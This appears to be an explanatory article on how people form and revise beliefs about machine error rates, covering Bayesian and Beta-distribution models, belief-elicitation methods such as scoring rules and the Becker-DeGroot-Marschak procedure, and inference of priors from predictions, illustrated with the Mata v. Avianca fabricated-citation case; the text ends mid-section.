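# What people expect of machine errors: measuring and modelling human priors

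## What a prior about machine errors is

A prior about machine errors is a person's belief, before seeing a given piece of evidence, about how often and on which tasks a machine will be wrong. The machine may be an autopilot, a diagnostic program or a chatbot. Few people can check everything a machine gives them, so they check where they expect mistakes. Wrong expectations lead them to check needlessly or miss errors. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists try to measure these expectations, model them mathematically, and find out how they change.

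In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz was looking for precedents to support a client who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a 2019 flight. He asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which produced several that he had not been able to find by his firm's usual methods. He cited them without confirming that they existed, and several turned out to be fictitious. He told the judge that he "did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases" and had thought it was drawing on a source he could not reach himself (Fortune, 2023).

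That belief was his prior. A prior is the belief a person holds before seeing a particular piece of evidence, in this case the opposing side's brief, which questioned whether the cases existed. The posterior is the belief a person holds after taking that evidence into account, and it becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Schwartz's posterior is harder to determine. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the judge found that the lawyers stood by the citations after that brief and only began to admit the truth on 25 May, nearly three months after the filing. Their conduct is an uncertain guide to their beliefs, because people can defend a machine's answer well after they have stopped believing it.

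Trust and reliance are also easy to confuse with belief. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the machine's output, as when Schwartz put ChatGPT's cases into a court filing. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often stop trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because engaging it takes too long. A lawyer may trust a research tool completely and still have to check it, because court rules make lawyers responsible for ensuring the accuracy of what they file, as the judge noted in the *Mata v.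 Avianca* sanctions opinion.

The other much-cited definition of trust, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by proposing that people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive, and that this produces the intention. The safest way to measure belief, trust and reliance is to ask about each separately, as Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) do in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They ask people to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI's next answer will be correct (belief), to rate on a five-point scale how much they agree with a statement that they trust the system (trust), and to choose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer (reliance).

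The vocabulary comes mostly from research on automation, where Thomas Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that trust might govern people's dealings with machines as it does their dealings with each other. Lee and See's review describes the failures that made this question urgent. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for a day and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and some paper-mill operators refused automated controllers that could have helped them. Research on advice-taking examines when people follow a recommendation, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. The third source is psychology's work on theory of mind, which is how people judge what others know and can do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) extends this to a "theory of machine"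 and models the resulting beliefs with item response theory, a method from educational testing.

### The four parts of a prior

If someone says a machine is right 80% of the time, they have given the level of their prior, which is the share of answers they expect it to get right. This leaves much of the prior unspecified.

Suppose two paralegals, Ruth and Daniel, use the same citation tool and both expect it to be right 80% of the time. Ruth has little evidence for her estimate, while Daniel feels he knows the tool well. The tool then cites a nonexistent case to each of them. Ruth's estimate drops to about 73% and Daniel's to about 79%. If both check every citation once their estimate falls below 75%, Ruth starts checking and Daniel does not. Their priors differ in strength, which is how much evidence it takes to change them, and a survey question about expected accuracy alone would not measure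 this difference.

The level also leaves out the error profile, which is how the chance of an error varies from task to task. One person may expect 95% accuracy on summaries and 65% on citations, while another expects 80% on both. Over equal numbers of summaries and citations, both expect the same average accuracy, but they will check different things. "Error profile" can also refer to the machine's actual pattern of errors, and the interesting cases are those where the expected and actual profiles differ. Lee and See describe a related notion, functional specificity, which is higher when a person's trust reflects the abilities of particular functions rather than the system as a whole.

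Finally, people assume links between tasks. Biswas and colleagues imagine a student who uses an AI to correct an essay's grammar and then, without hesitation, trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. The student treats success at grammar as evidence of skill at planning travel. Someone else could start with the same expectations for both tasks but regard them as unrelated, so a run of grammar mistakes wouldn't change how much that person trusted the itinerary.

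### Bayes' rule and imagined track records

The standard account of how a belief ought to change is Bayes' rule, after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior and $P(h \mid d)$ is the posterior. The likelihood, $P(d \mid h)$, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and $P(d)$ is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses under consideration.

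ChatGPT gave Schwartz a case that his firm's usual search could not find. Suppose, for illustration, that the search misses one in five real cases and all invented ones. A lawyer who initially saw a 30% chance that the case was invented should now put the chance at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68%. A lawyer who started at 1% should move to about 5%, and one who started at zero should stay there, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. According to the ABA Journal, Schwartz testified that he had falsely believed ChatGPT "could not possibly" be making cases up. Taken literally, that is a prior of zero, and he would have to explain the failed search some other way, such as by assuming that the case was in a database the firm could not access.

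Accuracy is a matter of degree, so a prior about it has to spread belief over every rate from 0 to 1. The usual tool is the Beta distribution. Writing $\theta$ for the machine's chance of being right,

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) interpret the two parameters as counts of imagined past observations, with $\alpha$ successes and $\beta$ failures. The level is the mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The strength is the total, $\alpha+\beta$, which expresses how firmly a person holds a belief, whether or not it came from observing real trials.

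The convenience of the Beta distribution lies in the updating. If the machine then gets $s$ answers right and $f$ wrong, the likelihood is $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}$. Multiplying this by the prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with $\alpha+s$ successes and $\beta+f$ failures. Real and imagined observations go into one pool. Ruth and Daniel's reactions follow by counting:

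| | Imagined record | Before | After one error | After one success | After ten errors running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 right, 2 wrong | 80% | 8/11, about 73% | 9/11, about 82% | 8/20, or 40% |
| Daniel | 80 right, 20 wrong | 80% | 80/101, about 79% | 81/101, about 80% | 80/110, about 73% |

Daniel's prior is ten times as strong as Ruth's, and it takes ten errors to bring him to where a single one brought her. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, write the rule with level and strength as separate quantities. With prior mean $p_0$ and strength $S$, the estimate after $c$ correct answers and $f$ failures is

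$$\frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

(Conventions differ slightly. Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, add one to each count, so that an empty record stands for complete openness about the rate. On their bookkeeping 8 and 2 "virtual examples" give a level of 9/12, or 75%.)

Ruth's estimate drops by about seven points after an error and rises by less than two after a success. This isn't unfair to the machine, because she already expected it to succeed and so learns little when it does. At a level of 80%, the rule gives an error four times the weight of a correct answer. A strong reaction to an error therefore doesn't prove bias unless we know how strong it should have been.

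Some models build in an extra penalty for failure. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust by a Beta distribution in which each success adds one weight to $\alpha$ and each failure adds a different weight to $\beta$. Over long experience, trust approaches the machine's true reliability only if the two weights are equal. If a success adds 20 and a failure 50, the values Guo and Yang use in an illustration, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time levels off at about 78%.

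A single Beta distribution treats all errors alike and can only move gradually. The MIT slides show the problem with a coin. If a person whose prior amounts to 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails sees 25 heads in a row, the formula gives a 50.6% chance of another head, but a sensible observer would suspect a trick coin. The remedy is to add a higher-level hypothesis that the coin may not be an ordinary one. Even if that hypothesis starts with a probability of only 1%, the 25 heads raise the odds in its favour to more than 10,000 to one. A lawyer who learns that a chatbot can invent a court case probably makes a similar discovery, which adds a failure to the tally and also changes what kind of machine the lawyer thinks it is.

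The same layering can represent an error profile and the links between tasks. Each task gets its own success rate, and the rates come from a shared distribution that the person also has to learn about. The slides note that, on this model, ten flips of each of 200 coins reveal more about a new coin than 2,000 flips of one coin. Likewise, a person learns more about how a system will do on an unfamiliar task from a few trials on many tasks than from many trials on one. In their multi-task work, Biswas and colleagues use as their rational benchmark a user who carries nothing over between unrelated tasks. This benchmark is right if the tasks really are unrelated. But if one system handles both grammar and travel, its success at grammar may well be some evidence about travel, and a rational user would then carry something over. How much depends on how strongly the system's abilities on the two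 tasks are correlated.

### Why machine errors are hard to foresee

People have a lifetime of practice at guessing what other people will get wrong, but this practice transfers badly to machines. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave people and 18 AI models short questions that need no expertise. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on visual ones (84%). The models did best on the mathematical questions (98%) and worst on the visual ones (83%). Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction gave people the most trouble and the models almost none, while counting objects in a picture was easy for people and among the hardest tasks for the models. The human and machine percentages are not comparable, because they come from different sets of questions,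 all written to make some model fail, so the relevant result is the reversed order. Someone who expected the models to fail where people do, which is called human projection, would have predicted the most errors on mathematical questions, where the models made the fewest.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that intuitions about how competence carries over from one task to another are badly wrong for current systems because these systems lack some of the abilities that produce human performance. On this view, the kind of failure is a problem as well as the number of failures.

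Knowing a machine's average accuracy helps less than one might hope. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats this as an information problem, in which users see a system's overall quality but need to know how good it is at the task in front of them. He compares the system to a bridge resting on pylons, where short spans are safe and long ones sag. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span but leaves that proportion at 80%. By analogy, a system can improve greatly on average and keep surprising its users.

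A model's answers to similar questions also don't reliably predict where it will fail. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. In between 61% and 85% of the families where one of the twelve best models had any failure, that model had trouble with exactly one question and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. These errors are not simply random, since different models tend to fail on the same version. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Something in that variant caused the failures, but a user would have had no obvious way to spot it beforehand. Researchers often can't do much better. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) observes that, in a large system, they rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires or whether the system computes them.

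A user can still learn where a machine is reliable by trying it out. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways and reliability changes abruptly between them, and that how fast the user learns depends on which tasks they can correctly treat as similar.

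## Asking people what errors they expect

The obvious way to learn what someone expects of a machine is to ask them. Elicitation is any procedure that turns a belief into a number or a distribution. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s, mainly to put experts' knowledge into Bayesian models. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews their methods. Many of these methods also apply to machine errors, because a machine's accuracy is a proportion and statisticians have studied beliefs about proportions from the start.

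### From one number to a whole distribution

The simplest method is to ask people for a 0–100 rating, as Biswas and colleagues did to measure belief. This gives the belief's level. The researchers asked for separate ratings for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, which also gave them a coarse error profile. The rating doesn't measure the belief's strength, since Ruth and Daniel would both answer 80, or the links between tasks.

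People who dislike percentages may find it easier to predict a count. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) did this in a lie-detection experiment. An AI had guessed which of three game-show contestants was telling the truth in each of five transcripts, and participants said how many of the five guesses they thought were correct. This too measures level, but in steps of 20 points, so someone who expects 70% has to pick three or four. The answer also combines a person's belief about the machine's accuracy with their belief about its luck on those five questions.

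The payment rule affects what a reported count means. One version of the lie-detection experiment paid $1.50 for exactly the right count and nothing otherwise. This rewards people for reporting the most likely count, which can differ from the average they expect. Someone sure that the machine is right 90% of the time should answer five out of five, which has a 59% chance, compared with 33% for four out of five. Converting that answer to a percentage would make it look as if this person expected no errors. Kelly and colleagues reduced the problem, at least for judgements of a fellow participant, by paying bonuses of up to $2 that were larger the closer the estimate was to the true score.

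A researcher can measure the strength of a person's expectation as well as its level by asking for quantiles. The person first gives a median, the accuracy that they think the machine is equally likely to be above or below. They then give a lower quartile, which they think the accuracy has a 25% chance of being below, and an upper quartile, which they think it has a 25% chance of being above. Ruth, with her imagined record of 8 right and 2 wrong, should put the quartiles at about 73% and 89%. Daniel, with 80 right and 20 wrong, should put them at about 77% and 83%. The analyst fits a Beta distribution to the answers, shows it to the person and invites corrections.

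Mikkola and colleagues advise against asking for a variance, because people interpret it badly. They also prefer asking for the median rather than the mean, because people who try to estimate the mean of a lopsided distribution drift towards the median. An alternative is to fix the ranges and ask for probabilities, such as the chance that the machine's accuracy lies between 70% and 80%. The review cites an experiment with 103 judges in which asking for quantiles did slightly but consistently better.

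With quantiles, the analyst still has to choose the shape of the distribution. In the roulette method, people draw the shape themselves by placing counters in bins. With 20 counters, each stands for 5% of the person's belief. Someone who has heard conflicting stories about a tool might put ten counters between 40% and 50% and ten between 90% and 100%. A rating would record this as 70%, a rate the person has ruled out. The method is popular, but the test of its validity and reliability that Mikkola and colleagues mention had only 12 subjects.

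A wide spread of counters is ambiguous. It could mean that the person is unsure of the machine's accuracy, or that they know it well and expect 95% on summaries and 65% on citations. To tell a weak prior from an uneven error profile, the researcher has to name one task per drawing. Even a full set of drawings doesn't show how the person expects accuracy on one task to relate to accuracy on another. People find correlations hard to judge, though Mikkola and colleagues report two experiments comparing six ways of eliciting them, in which asking for the correlation directly was a reasonable method. A conditional question is probably easier to understand, such as "If the tool turned out to be excellent at grammar, how accurate would you expect it to be at planning a trip?"

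### Paying for honest answers

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, so experimenters often pay for accuracy, but a badly chosen payment formula can reward exaggeration. Suppose a participant believes the machine has an 80% chance of being right, and will receive their stated probability in dollars if it is right and one dollar minus that probability if it is wrong. They can expect to earn 68 cents on average by honestly reporting 80%, but 80 cents by reporting 100%.

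A quadratic scoring rule removes the temptation by penalising the square of the error. The lie-detection experiment used one to elicit participants' confidence in their own guesses. With its amounts rounded to a dollar, a reported probability $r$ earns $1-(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. The same participant, who believes 80%, now faces these payments:

| Report | Payment if the machine is right | Payment if it is wrong | Average at a true belief of 80% |
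|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.83 |
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.84 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.80 |

Honesty pays best, and it does so for any belief. If the true belief is $p$, the average payment works out as

$$1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

and only the last term depends on the report. The formula also exposes a weakness. Misreporting by ten points costs one cent in a dollar, which is not much of a reason to think hard.

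The rule also works only if people care about nothing but the average payment. Reporting 50% earns 75 cents whatever happens, so a cautious person may shift their report towards 50%. If we model caution by letting satisfaction grow with the square root of money, a person whose true belief is 80% does best to report about 74%. A researcher who ignored this would overestimate how many errors cautious people expect from good machines.

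One solution is to pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize. Under this binarized scoring rule, a report of 80% brings a 96% chance of the prize if the machine is right and a 36% chance if it is wrong. Cautious people and gamblers both want the highest overall chance of winning, which they get by reporting honestly. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) says the main attraction of such schemes is that they need no assumption about attitudes to risk. *M Equilibrium* (2018) describes a simple way to run one, in which a computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 and the participant wins if their report is closer to the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) than at least one of the draws. Someone who reports 0.8 when the machine is right loses only if both draws are above 0.8. The chance of that is 4%, so they have a 96% chance of winning, as the rule requires.

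Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in 2022 that giving people detailed information about the binarized rule can make them report less truthfully. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) used the rule, with a $6 bonus, in an experiment where people judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Because of the 2022 finding, the experimenters told participants only that truthful reports would maximise their chance of the bonus, and offered the details afterwards.

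Paying people for accurate predictions can also interfere with the decisions being studied. A participant who has bet on the machine's answer can hedge by understating the machine's chances when asked for a prediction. Experimenters usually deal with this by randomly choosing whether to pay for the decision or the prediction. That doesn't help when people can influence the outcome they are predicting. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) considers a test-taker who earns money both for correct answers and for predicting their own performance. The test-taker may earn more overall by letting the prediction affect how they answer. Participants could do the same with a machine if they write its prompts, but not if its answers are fixed in advance.

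It isn't clear that payment is worth the trouble. Charness and colleagues (2021) found no significant gain in accuracy from complex payment schemes over simply asking. Their conclusion persuaded the lie-detection researchers to leave their main question about the AI unpaid. Charness and colleagues added, however, that the result reflects badly on current schemes and should not be read as endorsing unpaid questions.

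### Bidding for the machine's help

Another approach is to sell people the machine's help and infer their expectations from what they would pay. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this with an AI tool that draws diagrams, using a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Participants earned $0.50 if the tool drew the intended diagram. They entered the most they would pay to use the tool, out of money the experimenters had given them, and a computer then picked a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price and the tool attempted the task.

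The bid determines whether a person buys but not the price they pay, so they do best by bidding what they think an attempt is worth. Someone who gives the tool an 80% chance of success should value an attempt at 80% of $0.50, or $0.40. If they bid $0.30 and the price is $0.35, they miss a chance to buy the attempt for less than they think it is worth. If they bid $0.48 and the price is $0.45, they pay more than they think it is worth. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the bid divided by $0.50 therefore gives the chance of success they expect.

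Few people care only about average winnings. At a price of $0.40, our participant would be giving up a certain 40 cents for an 80% chance of 50 cents and a 20% chance of nothing. A cautious person with the same belief might stop at $0.35, which the researcher would read as a belief of 70%. Someone who enjoys gambling would bid more than $0.40, and the researcher would overestimate their belief. The researcher can't tell from a low bid alone whether someone has a low opinion of the machine or dislikes risk.

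Anthis and colleagues predicted that risk-averse people would bid less for a tool with a less predictable pattern of errors, because they would be less sure of its accuracy. This doesn't quite follow from the standard theory of risk, in which only the overall chance of winning matters for a single bet. An estimated 80% chance is worth the same however uncertain the estimate is. The prediction requires a dislike of unknown odds, which is separate from risk aversion and which many people may well have. The bids also depend on how well people expect to use the tool, because participants wrote the prompts themselves. In a separate question about difficulty, one possible answer was that the tool could do the task but the participant couldn't work out the prompt.

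Many people also misunderstand the procedure. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, tested a selling version in which participants owned a virtual object with a known value of either 60 or 30 units and named the lowest price they would accept. The best answer was the object's value or one unit more, but only 13% of those with the 60-unit object and 5% of those with the 30-unit object gave it. Most asked for too much, and the average prices were 73 and 54. People who spent longer reading the instructions did better, which suggests that confusion caused some of the errors. But Späth also cites a field experiment in Uganda in which around 86% of bids were rational.

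Späth concludes that the procedure suits comparisons better than exact valuations. This seems right for the direction of a difference but less so for its size, because a true gap of 30 units between the objects produced a gap of only 19 in the average prices. If the same compression happens when people bid for a machine's help, a study will underestimate the difference between two groups' expectations.

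A variant of the procedure uses probabilities instead of prices. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) describes it for people judging which of two containers a sample came from, and it would work equally well for a machine's answer. The participant names a probability, say 80%, and the computer draws a random percentage. If the draw is below 80%, the participant wins a prize when the machine is right. If the draw is 80% or higher, the drawn percentage is their chance of winning the same prize. An honest report always gives them the better of the two bets, and because the prize is fixed, their attitude to risk doesn't matter. Participants may again find the procedure confusing. *Who is More Bayesian* warns that finding the best report may be harder than working out the probability itself, and that people who are weak at mathematics may add noise to the results.

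### Strength from imagined successes and failures

Quantiles and counters measure how strongly people hold a belief by its spread, which many people find hard to put into words. Asking how they would react to evidence is more natural. Mikkola and colleagues describe two old ways of doing this. In the method of equivalent prior samples, people say how many observations their belief is worth. In the method of hypothetical future samples, they imagine seeing some data and say what they would believe then.

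Biswas and colleagues used the second idea. After the rating, they asked people to imagine that the AI's next answer was correct and to state its chance of being right on the following trial. Then they asked the same about an incorrect answer. Call the prior $b$, the belief after an imagined success $b_+$ and the belief after an imagined failure $b_-$. For a prior of strength $n$, the updating rule gives

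$$b_+ = \frac{bn + 1}{n+1}, \qquad b_- = \frac{bn}{n+1}$$

Multiplying the first equation by $n+1$ gives $b_+n + b_+ = bn + 1$. Collecting the terms in $n$, and doing the same with the second equation, gives

$$n = \frac{1-b_+}{b_+-b}, \qquad n = \frac{b_-}{b-b_-}$$

Suppose someone answers 80% at first, and would answer 82% after seeing one success or 72% after seeing one failure. The success formula gives 0.18/0.02 = 9, and the failure formula gives 0.72/0.08 = 9. This person's belief is equivalent to having seen nine answers, 7.2 of them right and 1.8 wrong.

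Agreement between the two strengths is a test of the Beta model, because the model has two unknowns and the person has supplied three numbers. Many plausible answers fail it. Someone who moves five points either way, to 85% and 75%, gets a strength of 3 from the success and 15 from the failure. This person has treated a success and a failure as equally informative, but at a level of 80% a failure is more informative. Another person might say 82% after a success and 60% after a failure, which gives strengths of 9 and 3. This person may be counting each error as three failures, since 7.2/(9 + 3) is 60%. That would be the kind of unequal weighting that Guo and Yang build into their model. Alternatively, a single error might make this person suspect a different kind of machine altogether. The two answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

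Disagreement can also come from small slips in setting the slider. If the person who meant 82% stops at 81%, the success formula gives 19 instead of 9, and at 83% it gives about 6. The failure formula is less sensitive, giving about 8 or 10 after a slip of one point either way. For a machine that people expect to be good, the question about failure is therefore a much better measure of strength, and the question about success is mostly useful as a check.

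In practice the method often fails. The experiment had 240 participants who each did three tasks, giving 720 participant-task blocks. In their later reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues obtained usable estimates of strength from 440 blocks, or 61%. They gave another 216 blocks a fallback value of 10. The remaining 64 had no usable estimate and fell outside the cap on fallbacks, so the researchers left them unassigned in the analyses that needed a strength. Answers were unusable if they lay outside the permitted range, moved the wrong way (a lower belief after a success, for instance), or were degenerate, as when someone gives the same number three times and the formulas divide by zero. The strictest rule for judging answers accepted 343 blocks, and a lenient one accepted 567.

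These failures matter less for averages than for individuals. The original study found that people revised their beliefs by roughly half the Bayesian amount, and this figure stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 whether the researchers used the strict rule, the lenient rule or fallback values of 5, 10 or 20. But the estimates are not reliable enough to tell a particular participant that their prior has a strength of 9. The benchmark also assumes that people predict their own reactions accurately. Someone who says they would take eight points off the machine for an error, and then takes off four, may have under-reacted to the error or mispredicted their reaction.

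### Rounding, timing and the meaning of an error

People use a 0–100 scale coarsely. They favour round numbers, and they may not move a slider until their opinion has changed enough to seem worth reporting. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report after feedback doesn't prove that someone's belief stayed the same. The problem is severe for strong priors. After one success, Daniel's estimate should rise from 80% to 80.2%, which a whole-number scale can't record. He would report 80% again, and the success formula would make his strength infinite.

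Asking about more evidence at once would help. If a person imagines $k$ failures in a row and then expects an accuracy of $b_k$, the strength is

$$n = \frac{k\,b_k}{b-b_k}$$

Ten failures should bring Daniel's estimate to 72.7%. If he rounds this to 73%, the formula still gives 104, close to his true strength of 100. But ten straight failures may convince him that the tool has broken, and then his answer no longer measures how firmly he held his original belief.

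Another remedy from the statistical literature is to ask for more answers than the model needs and find the distribution that fits them best overall. For the person who said 80%, 85% and 75%, minimising the squared errors gives a level of about 82% and a strength of about 10. That prior would have produced answers of 82%, 83% and 75%, all within about two percentage points of the person's own. In *Prior Knowledge Elicitation* (2024), the published version of the review, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues recommend treating the answers as noisy data about an underlying belief and estimating that belief by Bayes' rule. Both methods let the analyst keep people whom a strict consistency check would exclude.

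A good fit doesn't help if people haven't thought about their answers. Mikkola and colleagues write that most people can't express their knowledge as probabilities, although they will if asked. They also point out that mathematically equivalent questions can get different answers. Where percentages seem doubtful, a researcher can show people hypothetical results and ask which are likely. Ruth might find it easier to compare two lists of 20 citations, one with two fakes and the other with six, and say which looks more like her tool's work. To see whose judgement deserves weight, researchers can also include questions they already know the answers to. Most of these techniques come from long sessions between a statistician and an expert, and an online survey a few minutes long can use only some of them.

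When people are asked what they expect of an AI can affect both their answers and their choices. The lie-detection experiment asked its main question about the AI at the end, after participants had chosen between their own guesses and the AI's. By then they had seen all five of its guesses, though not whether they were right, and someone who had just adopted four of them might give a high figure to match. The researchers accepted this because they feared that asking earlier would change the choices. They then ran extra groups who answered before seeing the guesses, for the $1.50 reward. Expectations hardly differed, with a median of three out of five at either point, but asking early changed how often people switched to the guesses of the least accurate AI. This comparison is limited because the extra groups had only 30 people each and the researchers changed the timing and the payment together.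 A safer design would ask a separate group who never make the choice, but researchers would then no longer know what any one person both believed and did.

The last threat is that people may disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both expect that out of 100 citations, 5 will be to invented cases and 15 will be to real cases but with the wrong page number. Asked how often the tool is right, Ruth may say 80% and Daniel 95%, because only Ruth counts a wrong page number as an error. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with a known correct answer and showing it after each trial. For travel planning, they had to construct the answers by hand so that each problem had only one valid itinerary. Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no known correct answer, so a survey about it has to specify which faults count, on which tasks, and who decides. Asking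 how many of the next 20 citations will name a case that doesn't exist is better than asking how reliable the tool is.

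## Inferring expectations from choices and predictions

Most people can guess how long a film will run, but few could draw the distribution of film lengths. Expectations about machines may be similar. A lawyer may have a good sense of which citations to check but not know what error rate to put on a questionnaire. Cognitive scientists have found ways to infer, from people's predictions and choices, the prior that would explain them. These methods don't ask people about probability, but the researcher has to make an assumption about how people turn a belief into a prediction or choice.

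### Working back from predictions

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from a part, such as the total earnings of a film that has made $10 million so far, or the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 35 minutes.

Call the part $t$ and the total $T$. If we are equally likely to come across something at any point in its course, the likelihood of $t$ is $1/T$ for every total of at least $t$, and Bayes' rule gives

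$$p(T \mid t) \propto \frac{p(T)}{T}, \qquad T \ge t$$

The model's prediction is the median of this distribution, and the prior determines how it grows with $t$. Life spans cluster around 75, so 75 is a sensible prediction for a man of 18 or 51, but the prediction for a man who is already 75 should be a few years higher. Film takings follow a power law, $p(T) \propto T^{-\gamma}$, in which most films earn little and a few earn a great deal. The chance that the total exceeds some value $T^*$ is then $(t/T^*)^{\gamma}$. Setting this to one half gives $T^* = 2^{1/\gamma}\,t$, so the prediction is a fixed multiple of the takings so far, about 1.5 for real films. The prediction for a pharaoh's reign is the time reigned so far plus a constant.

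The students' median predictions for life spans, poem lengths, film lengths, film takings and congressional terms were indistinguishable from those of a Bayesian who knew the true statistics. Their predictions for pharaohs' reigns had the right form but were too high. A separate group of 35 students put a typical reign at 30 years, and a prior built on that figure closely matched the first group's predictions. Under that prior, a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years is expected to rule for another 12, compared with 6 or 7 under the true distribution. People's predictions can therefore reveal a mistaken belief, as a study of machine errors would need them to.

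Researchers disagreed about the true distribution of time spent on hold to a ticket office, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum tried three families of priors. A power law with $\gamma = 2.43$ best reproduced the students' predictions.

In a similar experiment, researchers could tell people how a new tool did on four questions and ask how many of the next 100 it will get right. Ruth, whose prior amounts to 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, should predict about 86 if the tool got all four right and 57 if it got all four wrong. The gap between the two predictions, as a proportion of the 100 questions, is $4/(n+4)$ for a prior of strength $n$. A gap of 29 points therefore gives a strength of about 10. Once the strength is known, the prior's level can be calculated from either prediction.

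This calculation uses two predictions from the same person, but the students made only one on each topic, so the researchers could fit only the group's answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply also titled *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, objected that a group can look Bayesian even when its members are not. They supposed that each person remembers just two examples, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answers with the smallest remembered value that is still possible. Averaging these answers over many people reproduced the results. A group of chatbot users could likewise appear to share a rich prior when each remembers only a couple of anecdotes.

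### Choosing the more plausible option

To map one person's prior, a researcher needs many answers from that person. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that explore a probability distribution by moving from one possibility to another, and Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, let a person decide the moves. Applied to a tool's error rate, the procedure would run like this:

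1. The computer shows two possible error rates, the current one and a proposed alternative.
2. The person picks the one that seems more plausible for this tool.
3. The chosen rate becomes the current one, and the computer proposes a new alternative at random, usually close to it.
4. After many rounds, the researcher discards the early choices, which depend on the starting point, and counts how often the chain visited each rate.

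The method assumes that people choose in proportion to plausibility. If $p(x)$ is the weight of the current rate in the person's prior and $p(x^*)$ the weight of the alternative, the person switches with probability

$$\frac{p(x^*)}{p(x^*) + p(x)}$$

Suppose a person's prior gives a 5% error rate a weight of 0.6 and a 20% rate a weight of 0.2. When choosing between the two, the person picks the 5% rate with probability 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Choosing this way makes the chain follow the prior. If 1,000 chains are distributed according to the prior, 600 are at the 5% rate and 200 are at the 20% rate. If each of these 800 chains gets the other rate as its alternative, a quarter of the 600 move to 20% and three quarters of the 200 move to 5%. That is 150 in each direction, so the totals stay the same. The same holds for every pair of rates, and chains that start from a different distribution approach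 this one over time.

The choice rule is odd because it has people pick the less plausible option a quarter of the time. Psychologists often observe this behaviour, called probability matching, but many people choose more consistently. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for this by raising each weight to a power. With a power of 2, the person picks the 5% rate with probability 0.36/0.40, or 90%, and the chain visits the two rates in a ratio of nine to one instead of three to one. The recovered prior still peaks in the right place but is too narrow. Ruth's record of 8 right and 2 wrong would come out as 15 right and 3 wrong, raising her level only from 80% to 83% but her strength from 10 to 18.

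Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on beliefs they had taught participants. They trained people to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height. The heights of the farmed fish followed a bell curve whose mean and spread differed between four groups of participants. Participants then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. Each person's choices formed three chains with different starting points, and the researchers kept about 60 choices from each. They analysed the results of 40 of the 50 people. Eight of the ten they excluded had chains that never crossed, a sign that the starting points still influenced the results. The recovered means were close to the taught ones. The recovered spreads were larger in the groups that had learned larger spreads, but tended to be too large, possibly because people misjudged the heights or chose less consistently than probability matching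 implies.

### Passing estimates down a chain

In iterated learning, people give an estimate at each step instead of choosing between two options, and that estimate generates the data for the next step. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed this process as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before.

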